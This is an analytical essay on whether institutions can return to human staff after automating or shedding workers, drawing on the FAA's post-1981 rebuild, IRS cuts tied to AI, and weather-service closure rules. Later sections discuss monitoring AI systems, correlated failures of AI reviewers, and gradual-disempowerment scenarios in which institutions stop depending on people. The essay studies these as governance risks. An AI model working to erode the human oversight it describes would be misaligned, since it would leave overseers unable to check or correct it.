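The FAA originally expected to lose 35% of recruits over both stages, which meant it would need about 1.5 recruits per controller. The New York Center needed nearly three times as many. It lost 243 fully qualified controllers in the strike, and replacing them all would have taken about 1,020 recruits, or one in thirteen of everyone who entered the academy nationwide up to late 1985. In four years the center replaced 57 of them, while the terminal radar facility replaced 68 of the 105 it had lost.

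According to Broach's figures, 27,925 people entered the academy over the whole recovery and 11,541 qualified at the first facility they joined, or about 2.4 recruits per controller. This ratio slightly overstates the waste, because some people who failed at a busy centre went on to work at a quieter airport.

A rough estimate of the total time follows from the same ratio:

years to rebuild ≈ years to train one person + (posts to fill × recruits per post) ÷ recruits a year.

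The FAA had lost about 9,800 fully qualified controllers, and the academy took in roughly 2,600 people a year. At 2.4 recruits per post, replacing them would take about nine years of intake, plus around three years for the last recruits to qualify, or about twelve years in all. Retirements would lengthen this and a lower staffing target would shorten it. An institution deciding whether a dismissal is reversible is most likely to consider the time it takes to train one controller, which is only a quarter of the total.

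### Finding the recruits

The FAA had traditionally hired former military controllers and people who knew a controller personally. There were too few of them, so it had to recruit from the general public and compete with private employers for able people under 31. An early advertisement showed an airliner taking off under a slogan like "Control the Skies". The agency printed it in red ink, and some readers thought the aircraft was in trouble.

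Broach writes in the summary that over 400,000 applicants took the aptitude test between 1981 and 1992, but according to a chapter in the same publication, that is the number of times the FAA administered the test. People could take it more than once, so there were fewer applicants. The FAA sent 25,277 of them to the academy based on their scores. The test cost about $20 a person and the academy about $10,000, so screening applicants with the test first saved a great deal of money. But the scores predicted how people would do at the academy and not whether they would qualify on the job, where failure cost the most.

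Paperwork also caused delays. In 1988 it still took an average of 18 months to hire a recruit and get them to the academy. The agency then redesigned the process and cut this to about six weeks, too late to help with most of the recovery.

The dismissed controllers were a faster source of labour because they already knew the work, and in 1986 some members of Congress proposed rehiring at least 500 of them a year. GAO said nobody knew how long they would need to retrain, how many wanted to return, or how the current staff would feel about it. The government kept them out until August 1993, when President Clinton let them apply. More than 5,000 applied within about six weeks, but by then the FAA was hiring only about 100 controllers a year. Some of the eleven-year recovery was therefore due to the political decision to keep them out rather than to how fast people can learn.

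### Too few teachers

The strike also removed most of the people who could train replacements. The number of trainees entering the system rose from 701 in 1980 to 3,416 in 1982, while a quarter of the qualified staff remained to teach them and control the traffic. The FAA had to use every available controller as an instructor, and GAO found trainees teaching other trainees. One controller, fully qualified for eight months and already on a second student, wrote: "I have no business giving OJT considering my current experience level." (OJT is on-the-job training.)

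The pressure seems to have lowered the qualification rate. Among academy graduates sent to centres, 63–66% of the 1982–84 classes qualified, compared with 80–83% of the 1989–91 classes. Carol Manning, who wrote that chapter of Broach's study, thinks later trainees probably got more attention from their instructors. But the FAA also changed its selection methods and courses over the same years, so she could not determine the cause.

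GAO's 1989 survey raises doubts about what the new controllers had learned. GAO asked staff at the 84 largest facilities to rate ten aspects of on-the-job training. A majority of fully qualified controllers rated four of them less than adequate: using backup systems, emergency procedures, controlling traffic in bad weather, and holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Between 41% and 47% of supervisors agreed, but at most 10% of facility managers did.

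These are opinions, and experienced workers often think poorly of newcomers. But controllers had singled out the same four subjects in 1985, and all four are about abnormal conditions. A trainee at a short-staffed facility gets plenty of practice at ordinary busy traffic, because that is where it needs help. Rare situations need deliberate teaching, which is easy to postpone. A rebuilt workforce can therefore look complete while it is still weak at operating under degraded conditions, which is what an automated service would most need it for.

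### When was the recovery complete?

The answer depends on the test.

| Test | When the FAA met it |
|---|---|
| Special traffic limits lifted | December 1983 |
| Traffic above its 1981 level | Fiscal year 1984 |
| The FAA's new target of about 12,500 controllers | September 1985 |
| Large-scale recruitment no longer needed | Early to mid-1992 |
| As many fully qualified controllers as before the strike | Still about 3,300 short in 1988 |

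Broach's summary dates the recovery to mid-1992, but the introduction to the same study puts the end of the rebuilding in mid-1995. The agency stopped mass hiring around the first date, and researchers stopped collecting data on the trainees at the second. Even in 1995 there were about 14,400 controllers, about 1,800 fewer than before the strike.

The FAA believed that its 16,200 controllers had been more than it needed, and it set a lower target soon after the strike. It met that target in four years, but only 66% of those controllers were fully qualified, compared with more than 80% before the strike. The agency's reports to Congress obscured this by counting "operational controllers", a group that included trainees certified on as few as two positions. In April 1985 the agency said that the centres had reached 82% of their operational goal. Five months later, only 53% of the controllers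 there were fully qualified.

The recovery also left the workforce unusually uniform in age. By 1996, 88% of controllers had joined after the strike, and most were in their thirties. People hired at the same time tend to retire at about the same time. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, retirements among the early-1980s recruits peaked in 2007, which forced the agency to hire heavily again about 25 years after the dismissals.

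### The automation that was supposed to help

While the FAA rebuilt a smaller workforce, it also planned to automate more of the work. GAO warned in 1986 that the first major labour-saving features would not arrive until at least the early 1990s. The most ambitious part of the automation, Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), was meant to take over some of the planning that centre controllers did in their heads.

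AERA did not arrive on time. In 1994, after long delays and rising costs, the FAA broke up the modernisation programme that was supposed to deliver it. Four years later, researchers in Broach's volume still described a revised AERA as a future system, and said they did not know enough about the proposed technology to work out how controllers' jobs would change. They expected to see the effects of data link, which sends text messages between controllers and cockpits, by the turn of the century. In its 2026 plan, the FAA still lists data link among the new tools it will deploy.

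AERA's delay shows the risk of dismissing staff because a new system is due by a certain date. An agency that had counted on AERA in 1981 would have waited more than seventeen years for it, about as long as it took to train several generations of controllers. The FAA itself did not dismiss anyone in expectation of AERA, and it would have wanted fewer controllers even without it.

### The shortage in 2026

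The United States is short of air traffic controllers again. AIN (2025) reports that GAO counted 13,164 at the end of fiscal year 2025, about 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights using the air traffic system grew by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. Overtime rose from 1.7% of controllers' working time in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million.

Total staffing is only 3% below its level in 2000, the busiest year, and traffic is 16% lower, so it is less clear that the workforce never really recovered from the 1981 strike, as Mark argues. The FAA blames more recent interruptions, including a budget freeze that left it 1,362 hires short between 2013 and 2015, the 2019 government shutdown and the pandemic. The strike can explain the wave of retirements around 2007, but the later missed hiring better explains today's gap. Because replacing controllers takes years, even a brief interruption causes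 a long shortage.

Training new air traffic controllers is still slow. A recruit can take more than two years to qualify, according to the FAA (2026), and up to four years at the most demanding facilities, according to the National Academies. AVweb's *GAO* gives a maximum of six years. Shepardson reports that more than 30% of academy trainees failed in 2024 and that the Transportation Department's inspector general found too few qualified instructors. The FAA names training capacity as the main limit on growth.

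Hiring figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast capacity is returning. The FAA reports that it hired 1,811 people in fiscal year 2024 but gained only 108 certified controllers, including those retraining after a move. It now plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028 and expects certified controllers to rise from 10,694 to 11,312 over that period, a gain of about one for every eleven people hired. Most of the other hires will drop out, still be in training or replace people who leave.

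In May 2026 the FAA lowered its staffing target from 14,633 to 12,563, Cooper reported for CNN. Most of the cut seems to come from a smaller allowance for leave, training and other duties. The agency accounts for these with a multiplier when it works out how many people it must employ to keep a position staffed, and it reduced the multiplier from 2.14 to 1.87. That change alone would lower the target by about 13%, and the whole cut was 14%.

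The FAA based the new model on a review by the National Academies, and says controllers now spend only about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic. It argues that raising this to five would give it the capacity it needs. But it expects to do this with automated scheduling tools, which it acknowledges in the plan that it doesn't have yet. According to Flying, the controllers' union had no part in the plan and disputes the model. Mark adds that two hours in a tower at Kennedy airport are much harder than two hours in a small town, so an average can't show how much more work people could safely do.

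The FAA is also turning to AI. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes an $875 million programme to make the airspace more efficient, and critics who say it won't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control. The AI tools in the FAA's workforce plan simulate the day's traffic so that planners can smooth out airline schedules and routes before anyone takes off. This could spare controllers some of the worst peaks, but people would still keep the aircraft apart. The FAA is hiring as fast as it can, rather than dismantling its workforce. As in the 1980s, though, the new target relies on savings from tools that the agency has yet to install.

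### Why other services came back faster

The Netherlands returned to hand-counted paper ballots less than two years after abandoning voting machines. Most Dutch voters were using the machines in 2006, when campaigners showed that they could be tampered with. The government withdrew its approval in 2007, and the whole country voted on paper in the European election of June 2009. The election date was fixed, but the count could run later into the night. Polling staff needed only a short briefing, almost any adult could do the work, and many of the older staff had probably counted paper ballots before.

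YouTube was able to return decisions to human reviewers within about six months in 2020 because it still employed them, so the case is almost no evidence of how long it takes to rebuild a dismissed workforce. In March the pandemic sent many of the reviewers home, and YouTube let software remove more videos without a person checking them first. The software took down far more videos than usual, including many that YouTube later restored on appeal. By September the company was giving more of the decisions back to people.

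The closest comparison with the controllers is two US Department of Agriculture research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture. In 2019 the department moved them from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the employees it told to relocate left the agencies instead. The agencies then published fewer reports and took longer to process grants. GAO found in 2022 that staff numbers and output had largely recovered after about two years, but that most employees were new and less experienced.

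| Case | Training needed | Experienced staff left | Outside supply | Room to reduce the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, 1981 | Two to five years | About a quarter | Small, mainly the military | Traffic limits for over two years |
| Dutch voting, 2007 | A short briefing | Probably many | Almost any adult | Slower counting only |
| YouTube, 2020 | None | Nearly all | Not needed | Software carried on, with more errors |
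| Agriculture research, 2019 | Years, mostly at university | A minority | Graduates and other agencies | Fewer reports, slower grants |

The differences depend on the supply of trained people outside the agency as well as on training time. An agricultural economist takes longer to educate than an air traffic controller, but universities provide most of that education and were still providing it in 2019, whereas the FAA had to train almost every controller itself. Even the FAA had some outside supply when the armed forces shrank in 1988. It hired about 600 military controllers, who skipped the academy's screening course and went directly to a facility. Outside supply also allowed the US weather service to start rehiring within months, and Indiana could bring back local caseworkers while its old contractors were still available.

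If an agency can reduce its service while it rebuilds its workforce, the wait is less dangerous but no shorter. The wait can also be longer, because people who get used to the reduced service put less pressure on the agency to restore it. Air traffic control had the opposite problem. Airlines wanted their flights back, and traffic returned before the staff did.

Trainers were the FAA's scarcest resource in 1981, but it still had about 3,400 people who had been doing the full job the week before. An inspectorate that had automated its work ten years earlier might have nobody still doing the job. It would have to retrain its trainers first, and the FAA's eleven-year rebuild did not include that step.

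## Is it harder to go back when the replacement is AI?

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, said it was "untenable" to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves or corrects what an AI system does, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop. Phogat compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over is still responsible.

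Rojas was discussing IT and security, not farm inspection. The cuts came first, as they did in the short-staffed weather offices of 2025, and Rojas expects AI to fill the gap. An agency that cuts staff before bringing in AI may never have people and AI doing the same work side by side, so it won't know how they compare.

Agencies also use AI to write regulations. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that agencies don't acknowledge when they have used AI on a specific rule, and that AI-written text can go undetected (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). People who want to challenge a rule in court over the agency's use of AI therefore can't tell which rules to challenge. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that agencies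 will find it harder to explain and defend their decisions. An agency that doesn't record which text AI drafted would also struggle to tell how much drafting skill its staff still have.

### Did the IRS cut its staff because of AI?

The *Snapshot Report* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), counts 31,273 IRS employees who left or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. They made up about 30% of the workforce and included about a third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits. The IRS lost 43% of its employees under 25 and 40% of those aged 55 or older, so many of its newest staff left, along with many of the people who could have taught them.

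| Fiscal year | Audit and collection staff at year end | Audit revenue (2023 = 100) | All enforcement revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | 100 | – |
| 2024 | 27,217 | 141 | $98.7 billion |
| 2025 | 19,612 | 92 | $93.8 billion |

*TIGTA's figures, from the Journal of Accountancy. The audit index follows from its percentages.*

By January 2026 the audit and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517. In fiscal 2025 the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals than the year before, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) reports that checks on tax-exempt organisations also fell, mostly because of workforce changes and how the IRS allocated its resources.

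TIGTA says the IRS made the cuts to comply with the president's executive orders on reducing the federal workforce. AI was not the main stated reason. Money was also running out. Congress gave the agency a large supplement in 2022 but has since taken back $53 billion, 78% of it from enforcement, according to the Tax Policy Center (2026).

Officials cited AI when they argued that the cuts would do little harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that "smarter IT" and "this AI boom" would improve collections, Lawder reported for Reuters. He also said that training staff for high-end audits takes years, presumably meaning that recent hires were not yet bringing in much money. But anyone hired to replace them would need the same training. The Accountant, citing the New York Times, reports that officials expected technology to reduce the number of people needed for investigations,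 but that the government had published no comprehensive plan for this.

By 2026 the agency's budget included a plan to use technology to make up for a further reduction in staff, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). According to the budget document, the IRS "would be unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount" without modernisation. Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that in October the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, was promoting an "AI-first IRS". The IRS had made more than 4,000 hires that year, but its headcount had barely changed. AI therefore doesn't seem to have caused the largest cuts, but the agency now uses it to justify staying small.

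The results so far are mixed. *Less people and better results* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS says it met its goals for the 2026 filing season after losing 27% of its staff. Bisignano told senators that enforcement revenue was up 12% this year (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts*). But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Audits can take years to bring in money, so some of this year's revenue probably comes from audits that began before the cuts. Staffing also peaked in 2024 after a brief hiring spree, so part of the fall since then only reverses that spree. TIGTA considers the current headcount "consistent with historical staffing" but adds that many experienced employees have left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce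 issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*).

More than 21,000 IRS employees accepted deferred resignation, which let them stop working and stay on the payroll for months. The IRS later invited 1,262 of them to return, but by January 2026 only 422 had. They had been away for less than a year, so they should have been among the easiest to bring back. The agency also moved 1,173 employees from other units, more than half of them from senior grades, to help taxpayers during the filing season.

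### No one left to hire

The weather service and the Agriculture Department's research agencies could start rehiring quickly because trained people were available outside those agencies. Older automation usually affected one trade at a time, so software that set railway routes, for example, did not affect the supply of accountants.

General-purpose AI could replace people in many professions within the same few years. If tax agencies, accountancy firms and company finance departments all stopped hiring juniors, a tax agency that wanted auditors back would find few to hire. Students would have less reason to study accounting, and universities would eventually close courses. The agency would then have to train auditors from scratch itself, as the FAA did with controllers, and other agencies might compete for the same recruits.

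This forecast rests mostly on evidence about companies' intentions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites Amazon's chief executive, who expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce, and Salesforce, which said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs. Rohde accepts that such examples don't prove AI is replacing workers one for one. A profession could also shrink a great deal and still provide enough people to restart a small inspectorate.

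### Losing the people who would notice

AI can also replace the people who would notice its failures. Most of the IRS's AI tools for finding tax evasion give each case a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit. Only the audit shows whether the AI was right. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that fewer audits may leave too little data to train new models or to retrain old ones when tax law changes. An agency that cuts its auditors loses its human fallback and much of the evidence it needs to tell whether the AI still works.

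Rohde describes how managers could miss such a loss, in five steps:

1. AI produces plausible work.
2. Managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying human ability.
3. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside AI suppliers.
4. Checking takes up more time, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer apprentices enter the profession.
5. As many organisations do this, the economy becomes more fragile.

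Rohde calls the mistake in the second step "capability masking" and the later loss "capability erosion". Rohde draws together other people's research, mostly on software development, and extends the argument to other professions by analogy. The paper doesn't measure erosion in any institution.

In a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR, experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is more relevant here, because an agency that relies on its staff's impressions could also be wrong about whether AI saves time.

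IRS enforcement revenue fell by only 5% in fiscal 2025, while audit revenue fell by 35%. Collections held up largely because the agency had resumed sending automated notices after a pause during the pandemic. These notices are ordinary automation rather than AI, but a manager who watched only total enforcement revenue would have missed most of the decline in auditing.

Better AI would weaken Rohde's argument if it really could do the auditors' work, because managers who concluded that it could would be right. But it would also strengthen the argument, because those managers would have even less reason to keep people in practice, so fewer people would be able to take over if the system later failed.

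### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as elections, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People can withhold their labour or money, which gives institutions a reason to treat them well even where those controls are weak.

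This second reason weakens if AI does more of the work. Competition pushes each institution to replace people, because rivals that do so become cheaper or faster. Companies that no longer depend on workers can then lobby for rules that favour automation, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its citizens. Nobody has to plan this, and the AI systems don't have to be hostile. The explicit controls remain, but people may no longer have enough influence to change course with them.

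Inspectors and caseworkers are a small part of this dependence, because a government that needs them to carry out a policy has to deal with their objections. This check can be weak, as in Robodebt, where managers carried on despite officers' objections. But the officers left written warnings and later testified. A government could have its AI systems keep such records too, though it would also decide who could read them.

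Kulveit and colleagues argue with good reason that institutions respond to the people they depend on. Whether AI would remove that dependence, and whether people could then recover their influence, is conjecture. Oil-funded governments are a partial comparison because they need less from taxpayers. Many are unaccountable, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway's government still needs its citizens' work.

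*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a point at which the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible. Sahoo imagines governments after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. These governments keep moving money and analysts to whatever crisis is most visible, and they lose the experts who would have prevented future problems. Human capacity eventually falls so low that rebuilding it means competing for money with AI systems that already do the work, and no institution acting on its ordinary incentives would pay for it.

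This reversibility threshold differs from the one in Battu's model, where practice itself builds less skill once few experts remain. Sahoo's threshold depends on what a government is willing to spend, so a government determined to rebuild could still do so at a high price. The FAA paid for an eleven-year recovery after 1981 because aircraft couldn't fly safely without controllers. If software had been handling the traffic fairly well, Congress would have had much less reason to pay for nearly 28,000 recruits.

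In Sahoo's simulations, capacity reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if governments adopt common safeguards such as ways to contest automated decisions. These figures rest on assumptions about an imagined government, so they are not a sound basis for planning. The more useful idea is that a loss can become permanent because nobody with a budget has a reason to reverse it, even though people could still learn the work.

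### How AI could make it easier to go back

AI could also speed up rebuilding. An AI tutor could ease the kind of instructor shortage that the FAA had after 1981. It could teach thousands of trainees at once, take them through past accidents and invent new failures for them to handle. The direct evidence is limited to one encouraging colonoscopy study of six doctors. A tutor can't teach what nobody recorded, so experts would need to explain their reasoning while still employed. Someone would also have to judge whether the trainees were ready.

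AI can help an organisation recover knowledge it has nearly lost. GAO describes IRS tools that read old program code, explain what it does and draft a modern replacement. One works on a system whose programming language is 60 years old. The IRS expects to need fewer people who know such languages, which few young programmers learn. But the people who do know them are best able to check whether the AI has explained the code correctly, so the IRS would be wise to keep some of them until it has tested the replacement.

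A second AI system could also serve as the fallback, but it gives less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each system misses 5% of bad decisions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one bad decision in 400. If the second system misses half of the bad decisions the first one missed, both will miss one in 40. Two AI reviewers built on the same model could fail together, as the main and backup systems did at NATS.

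### Could AI check what nobody checks now?

Human review often covers only a small share of cases. Before Robodebt, Australia's benefit investigators could check only about one in nine of the people whose records didn't match. An imperfect AI reviewer could still be better than no reviewer for the people they couldn't check.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the courts and legislators who oversee agencies. Agencies need experts to regulate complex technology, but outsiders find expert decisions hard to follow, so courts now mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure. These procedures are slow and still don't make the decisions easy to understand. A recent change to a single air-quality limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

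Caputo argues that AI could make government more "scrutable". It could translate technical material into plain terms, point out the assumptions behind a decision, and let a judge or a member of Congress query a huge record with little effort. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they used, covering its purpose, tests and versions. These files would also help an agency return the work to people, because its staff could see what the software had been doing.

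The economist James Broughel disagrees in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), arguing that the reasons an agency publishes may differ from those that drove its decision. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may produce better justifications for the same decisions. Expert-sounding public comments also take almost no effort to write with AI, so officials may start to ignore all comments, including those from people who know the subject. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake.

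In reply, Caputo suggests that Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which would change the incentives. But Caputo accepts that better technology might not make agencies more accountable and that legal reforms are probably needed too.

The benefit scandals support both of them. An outside reviewer with access to Michigan's files might have noticed the software's errors early. In Australia, officials already had written warnings, so another from a machine would have helped only if it had reached someone willing and able to stop the scheme. Caputo's proposal is therefore most promising when the reviewer works for someone outside the agency.

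### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more general reason for optimism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on that progress. If they are right, agencies will have time to compare AI with their staff and correct mistakes, and professions will shrink gradually, which makes a sudden shortage of outside experts less likely.

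But agencies can cut staff much faster than they adopt technology. In June 2025, 77 of the 126 uses of AI on the IRS's internal list were still in development. Seven months later, about 30% of the agency's workforce had left or agreed to leave. Slow adoption gives an agency time to reconsider only if it keeps its staff. Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and keeping trained people who can take over from AI is one form of resilience.

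### Who can judge the AI?

A government that relies on AI needs people who can tell whether it works. The IRS lost these people faster than it lost staff overall. The team that oversees its use of AI told GAO that it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part-time. The agency had not identified which AI skills it needed or planned how to replace the ones it had lost, and a hiring freeze limited what it could do.

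GAO also found that the IRS's list of AI systems left out several tools that contractors had provided to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the system was supposed to benefit the agency. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it brought back independent expert review for its highest-impact systems. These reviews will still depend on having enough qualified people to do them.

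The IRS also depends heavily on suppliers. About 80% of its AI uses involved some contracting, and its procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in spring 2025. The remaining officials struggled to answer questions about existing contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left. The FAA was in a similar position with Boeing.

The federal government as a whole pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Neither source shows whether governments have enough specialists to judge the most capable AI models. Losses at a tax agency are weak evidence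 about bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which employs people to do that work.

A small team can measure how often an AI system gets routine decisions wrong without relying on another AI. Suppose experts choose 400 decisions at random, work out the right answers by hand and find that the AI got 5% of them wrong. The true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million. At the pace of Australia's investigators in 2014, checking 400 files would take less than a week. But if a serious error affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of including an affected case.

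This method also requires people who can work out the right answer. When an AI system uses more information than people can follow, or does work that experts can't do themselves, checking it becomes what Bainbridge called an impossible task. Caputo hopes researchers will find ways to inspect a model's internal reasoning and to supervise systems more capable than their overseers, but treats this as more speculative than the rest of the proposal. Until such methods are reliable, governments can check AI independently only in areas where they still have human experts. Even there, a team large enough to find that the AI was failing would usually be far too small to take over its work.

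## Which rules keep a return to human oversight possible, and what do they cost?

Lawmakers and regulators can keep an institution from becoming dependent on an automated system. They can require it to prove that it can manage without its staff before it lays them off, to keep some people in practice, or to plan how it would stop using the system.

### Proof before closure

In the late 1980s the US National Weather Service planned to shrink from about 250 field offices to about 120, relying on new radars, computers and automatic sensors. Under the U.S. Congress's *Weather Service Modernization Act* (1992), it could not close, merge, move or automate an office until the commerce secretary had certified that service would not get worse. The Act also banned closures under the plan before 1996. Certification worked like this:

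1. The service gave notice in its annual plan to Congress.
2. The responsible meteorologist compared the services before and after the change and recommended certification.
3. A committee of twelve could review the case. Five members came from federal agencies and seven from outside groups such as emergency services, the news media, the staff union and pilots.
4. The service published the proposal and took public comments for 60 days.
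5. The secretary made the decision and sent the final certificate to Congress.

A liaison officer then had to stay in the area for at least two years.

The rule delayed many closures but prevented few. The National Weather Service's *Weather Service Modernization Criteria* (1996) set the final tests for closing an office only in October 1996, nine months after the ban ended. NOAA's *Final Certification for the Combined Consolidation and/or Automation and Closure* (1998) lists 80 closures, which the agency approved in May 1998, sixteen months after proposing them. The National Weather Service (1998) announced another 52 that December. A few offices on the original closure list stayed open, including those in Caribou, Maine, and Key West, Florida, which became full forecast offices, according to the National Weather Service's *NWS Huntsville History*.

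The ban on worse service probably did more to improve the replacement equipment. A panel of experts found places where the new radar network gave worse coverage than the old one. Because of the ban, the National Weather Service added three radars in 1997 and 1998 and more later, according to the National Research Council's *The National Weather Service Modernization and Associated Restructuring* (2012).

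### What the certificates proved

The National Weather Service's staff union complained that the agency's tests were only "process criteria" with no statistical measure of service. The agency replied in *Weather Service Modernization Criteria* (1994) that valid statistics would take at least a year to collect after each change. It accepted that closures needed such evidence, but for mergers it relied partly on asking local users whether service had suffered.

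Some of those users said it had. At International Falls, Minnesota, the acting head of a national park wrote that forecasts had become much less reliable since the local office lost its duties. The agency answered that its Duluth office had always written those forecasts, so the move could not have changed them. It had better evidence for Alamosa, Colorado, where the share of severe weather it detected had risen from 4% to 42%. For four airports where people objected to automatic sensors working alone, the agency cited a survey sent to 10,000 pilots. Only 1,027 replied, and pilots' acceptance of a sensor is weak evidence that it detects freezing rain.

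The sensors did get one proper test. By late 1994 the agency had stopped putting new ones into official use because of faults, and Congress's auditors found that six of the eight types did not meet their specifications. According to the National Research Council, the agency then compared the machines with human observers for six months at 26 sites. The machines generally did well but had more short failures than expected, which led to modifications. The agency could run this test because all the human observers were still working.

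In December 1997 the weather office in Huntsville, Alabama, handed responsibility for warnings to Birmingham, but its staff stayed on around the clock with no official duties. Fox News' *Forecast Calls for More Federal Spending* puts the cost of the idle office at close to half a million dollars a year. It also cites an agency source who said that average tornado warning time had risen from seven minutes under Huntsville to fourteen under Birmingham. But a new radar had started operating nearby five months before the handover, and the Huntsville staff never had access to its data. The figures compare local staff using an old radar with distant staff using a new one, so we can't tell from them whether local staff still added anything.

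The oversight committee recommended closing the office in December 1999, but local protests kept it open, and Congress later paid $3 million to start a full forecast office there. The manager had filled all 18 posts by August 2002, and the office opened in January 2003. Only two of the staff had worked at the old office, and many came from neighbouring ones. This quick return therefore depended on other offices that had kept doing the work.

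The Act also has a large gap, because it applies when the agency decides to close, merge, move or automate an office, and people can leave without any such decision. The term for this in the Code of Federal Regulations is an "unplanned decrease in staff", which includes resignations and retirements. During the staff losses of 2025, a 30-year veteran of the agency told Harvey (2025) that some offices could not operate overnight. A stronger rule would also set a minimum number of qualified people and require a review when an office fell below it.

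### Regular practice

A headcount rule doesn't test whether people still have the skill, so aviation regulators also require recent practice. A US airline pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days must requalify, often in a simulator.

A rule requiring recent landings is easy to check because airlines already record every landing, but it covers little of what a pilot might need in a failure. The airline pilots who followed a faulty altimeter in Casner's experiment were presumably all up to date on their landings. Since 2013 the FAA has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often they did.

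European rules for air traffic controllers are closer to what a fallback needs. A controller who has been away from a unit's traffic for more than 90 days can't simply return to it, and refresher training must cover emergencies and other abnormal situations. But each unit sets its own minimum working hours, so a short-staffed unit has a reason to set them low.

Controllers stay in practice by doing their jobs, but an inspector whose work a machine now does needs paid hours set aside for practice.

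A drill tests the organisation as well as the individual. Managers switch off the automation, in a simulator or for part of a real shift, and measure how long staff take to get the service running and how much work they can handle. A useful requirement would set targets for both in advance, such as 40% of normal output within two hours, because otherwise managers can call almost any result a success.

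Drills can mislead if managers announce them in advance or hold them on quiet days with the best staff. Live drills also cause delays for the public and can create the danger they are meant to prepare for. Simulators avoid the delays and the danger, but staff can use them to train only for faults that the designers thought of, as Bainbridge warned.

### A share of cases for people

An institution can also reserve some real work for people. The FAA has a similar arrangement with Boeing, in which FAA inspectors and Boeing staff take weekly turns certifying aircraft.

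As an illustration, suppose an agency decides 200,000 cases a year and an officer can handle 500, so doing everything by hand would take 400 officers. If the agency reserves 2% of cases for officers, it keeps eight of them fully employed. If it then has to abandon automation and each qualified officer can train two recruits a year, the number of officers triples annually and reaches 400 in about three and a half years.

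Reserving 10% of cases would keep 40 officers and cut the rebuilding time to about two years. This costs five times as much and saves only about a year and a half, so most of the benefit comes from keeping a small initial group of teachers. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes new officers can teach as soon as they qualify, which worked badly for the FAA after 1981.

The agency should choose at random which cases to reserve for officers. If managers choose, officers may get only the easy cases, or only the strange ones that the machine rejects. Officers also need to decide before they see the machine's answer, because otherwise they are practising agreeing with it. The agency can then continuously measure how often officers and the machine disagree.

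The main argument against reserving cases for human officers is that it is unfair. If the machine is more accurate, people whose cases go to an officer get worse decisions so that the officer can train. The agency could have the machine decide those cases too and send disagreements to a senior officer, but it would then pay for up to three decisions per case instead of one.

### Exit plans

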